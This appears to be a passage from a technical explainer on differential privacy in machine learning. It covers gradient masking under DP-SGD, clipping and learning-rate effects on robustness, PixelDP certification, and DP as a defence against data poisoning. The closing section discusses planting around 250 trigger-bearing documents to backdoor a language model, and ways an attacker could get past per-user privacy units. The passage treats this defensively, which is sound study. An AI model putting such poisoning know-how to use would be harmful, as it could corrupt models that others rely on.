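*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) examined that exception on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Against some of the noisiest networks, the success rate of projected gradient descent stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100 per cent. The paper then tested an attack that uses no gradients. This attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards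 the original digit, keeping only changes that leave it misclassified. The table shows how often this attack succeeded against one type of network. Here σ sets the amount of noise relative to the clipping limit C.

| Training | Success with an L2 change of up to 1 | Success with an L2 change of up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 21.6% | 70.9% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 86.9% | 99.9% |
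| DP-SGD, σ = 2, C = 10 | 98.3% | 100.0% |

The last network appeared robust because its gradients were misleading, a problem Athalye and colleagues had found in defences for image classifiers. Many of the private networks' gradients were zero, and others were far larger than the ordinary network's, so they were of little use to a gradient-based attacker.

The two networks with σ = 1.3 have the same epsilon and delta because the noise grows in proportion to C. Yet one is about four times as easy to fool as the other within the smaller budget. A criterion that sets only epsilon and delta therefore does not determine the classifier's robustness.

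A later overview, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), mistakenly cites this study as showing that the success rate of membership inference rose from 19 to 95 per cent. Those figures describe attacks that fool the classifier. Readers of the overview could wrongly conclude that DP-SGD makes it easier to find out who was in the training data.

### When private training gives robust classifiers

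Bu and Zhang (2022) argue in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* that earlier studies used unsuitable settings. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with an epsilon of 2 and varied the learning rate, which doesn't affect the privacy guarantee. They then attacked the classifiers with 20 steps of projected gradient descent and a perturbation budget of 2/255.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
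|---|---|---|
| Private, learning rate best for robustness | 89.45% | 81.03% |
| Private, learning rate best for clean accuracy | 92.70% | 26.97% |
| Not private, learning rate best for robustness | 94.31% | 79.57% |
| Not private, learning rate best for clean accuracy | 94.60% | 55.87% |

A developer who chose the private classifier with the highest clean accuracy would gain 3 points of clean accuracy but lose 54 points under attack. With the best settings for robustness, private and ordinary training do about equally well under attack. Bu and Zhang report larger advantages for private training in other tests, including 16 points with an attack budget of 4/255.

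Their theoretical explanation depends on clipping. Suppose a simple classifier separates two classes, and the examples in one class vary much more than those in the other. In ordinary training, the more varied class produces larger gradients and moves the boundary towards the position with the best clean accuracy. Clipping gives every example the same influence, so training can settle on a boundary that is slightly less accurate but harder to attack. This argument doesn't involve the noise. It also covers only a classifier that learns where to put the boundary, so it can't show that larger networks behave the same way.

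Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, reach a less favourable conclusion for small networks that learn their own features. They prove an upper bound on the loss under attack, with a term proportional to

√(T × d) × σₙ

where T is the number of training steps, d the size of the input and σₙ the standard deviation of the noise. Random noise accumulates in the network's parameters, and larger parameters magnify any change an attacker makes to the input.

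A higher upper bound doesn't prove that the actual loss is higher. In experiments on artificial data, the loss under attack rose with the noise, but only for some groups of examples. On CIFAR-10, a network with an epsilon of 3 classified 58 per cent of images correctly when they were clean and 3 per cent under attack. Xu and Chen give no figures for a network trained without privacy, and ordinary networks also do very badly under attack, so this result doesn't show how much of the weakness comes from DP-SGD.

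Pre-training may partly explain the disagreement. Bu and Zhang used networks pre-trained on public images, whereas Boenisch and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. Pre-training helps less when the private images differ from the public ones. When Xu and Chen rotated the private CIFAR-10 images by 67.5 degrees, the clean accuracy of one pre-trained network fell from 91 to 37 per cent. The bank's close-up photographs of identity cards may differ just as much from ordinary web images, so the bank can't assume Bu and Zhang's results will apply.

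The evidence doesn't support a general rule that DP-SGD helps or harms robustness. The bank should attack the private classifier with gradient-based and gradient-free methods, and choose the clipping limit and learning rate that give the highest accuracy under attack. It can do these trial runs on invented cards so that they don't use up any of its epsilon.

The bank could also combine DP-SGD with adversarial training. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* warns that this takes much more time and memory and makes the privacy accounting harder, because each photograph produces several altered copies. If the bank clipped each copy's gradient separately, one customer's card could have several times the intended influence. It should average the gradients of all copies of a card and then clip the average, so that the card contributes no more than C.

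### Noise in training and noise at prediction

DP-SGD adds noise during training to hide individual records. Other methods add noise whenever the trained classifier processes an image, to limit the effect of an attacker's changes to that image. Both can use the mathematics of differential privacy, but their guarantees are unrelated.

| | Noise in training | Noise at prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Example | DP-SGD | PixelDP |
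| What may differ | One training record | The pixels of one image, within a budget |
| What stays nearly the same | The distribution of trained models | The classifier's average scores |
| Attack it limits | Membership inference | Evasion |

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, introduced PixelDP. Ordinary differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one record. PixelDP compares two images that differ by no more than the perturbation budget. It works as follows:

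1. The developer adds a noise layer to the network. The amount of noise depends on how far a permitted change to the image could move the values entering that layer.
2. The classifier processes each image many times with fresh noise and averages the scores for each label.
3. The differential-privacy inequality limits how much any permitted change can raise or lower an average score.
4. If the leading label would stay ahead even in the worst case, the classifier certifies its answer.

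Let s be the average score of the leading label and t that of the runner-up, both between 0 and 1. An attacker can lower the first at most to (s − δ)/e^ε and raise the second at most to e^ε × t + δ. The answer is therefore safe if

s > e^(2ε) × t + (1 + e^ε) × δ

Suppose ε = 1, δ = 0.01, s = 0.80 and t = 0.10. In the worst case, the leading score falls to 0.291 and the runner-up score rises to 0.282, so the label can't change. If the runner-up score were 0.12, it could rise to 0.336, and the classifier couldn't certify the answer. In practice, the developer can only estimate the average scores and must allow for the margin of error. More repetitions make a wrong certificate less likely, as in randomised smoothing.

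The epsilon in this calculation applies to changes in the input and gives no privacy guarantee for the training data. Song and colleagues' membership inference attack was correct 64.43 per cent of the time on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with PixelDP, compared with 55.85 per cent on an ordinary classifier. A buyer told that a classifier "uses differential privacy" should therefore ask whether the guarantee covers training records or changes to the input.

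A developer can train a classifier that has both robustness and privacy guarantees. *Augment then Smooth* (2023) describes DP-CERT, which trains a classifier with DP-SGD on images with added noise or other changes, so that its predictions can later be certified as robust. The acceptance criterion for such a classifier needs an epsilon and delta for the training records, and a minimum share of test images that are both correctly labelled and certified at a stated perturbation budget.

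### Privacy measures as defences against poisoning

Differential privacy also limits the effect of a few planted examples. Suppose that without planted examples, the model has a 0.1 per cent chance of showing the behaviour the attacker wants. If epsilon is 2 for each sequence and delta is negligible, one planted sequence can raise that chance to at most 0.74 per cent. The group bound is 40 per cent for three planted sequences, and for four it exceeds 100 per cent and therefore provides no guarantee.

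For 250 planted sequences, the group bound gives an epsilon of 500 and a factor of about 10²¹⁷. To guarantee an epsilon of 2 for all 250 together, the developer would need an epsilon of 0.008 for each, which requires far more noise. Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted documents needed for an attack stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow, so collecting more data doesn't solve the problem.

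Although the group bound is useless here, clipping and noise may still hinder the attack. In a rough calculation with VaultGemma's settings, the program selects each sequence about four times, so 250 planted sequences make about 1,000 contributions, each no longer than C. If they all pushed the parameters in the same direction, they would total at most 1,000 × C. Over 100,000 steps, the noise in that direction typically adds up to about 194 × C, which would hide one planted sequence, but 250 could stand out clearly. Real contributions would not align perfectly, and the other training data might counteract them, so the developer would need an experiment to find out whether the attack works. The developer can plant 250 documents with a harmless trigger in a trial run and measure the attack success rate.

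The unit of privacy also affects how well the guarantee limits poisoning. If the guarantee covers everything one person contributes, 250 documents from a single account count as one unit, and an epsilon of 2 limits their combined effect. An attacker can get around this by opening 250 accounts, unless opening an account requires something hard to fake. This would be difficult at the hospital, where patients can't easily register 250 times, but easier with web data, since anyone can publish pages on 250 websites.

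Deduplication can stop an attack from growing if other websites copy a planted page, but it misses planted documents that share only a short trigger. Shortening the minimum match to the length of a trigger would flag many ordinary phrases. The developer therefore also has to check where the data come from and test the finished model for unwanted behaviour.
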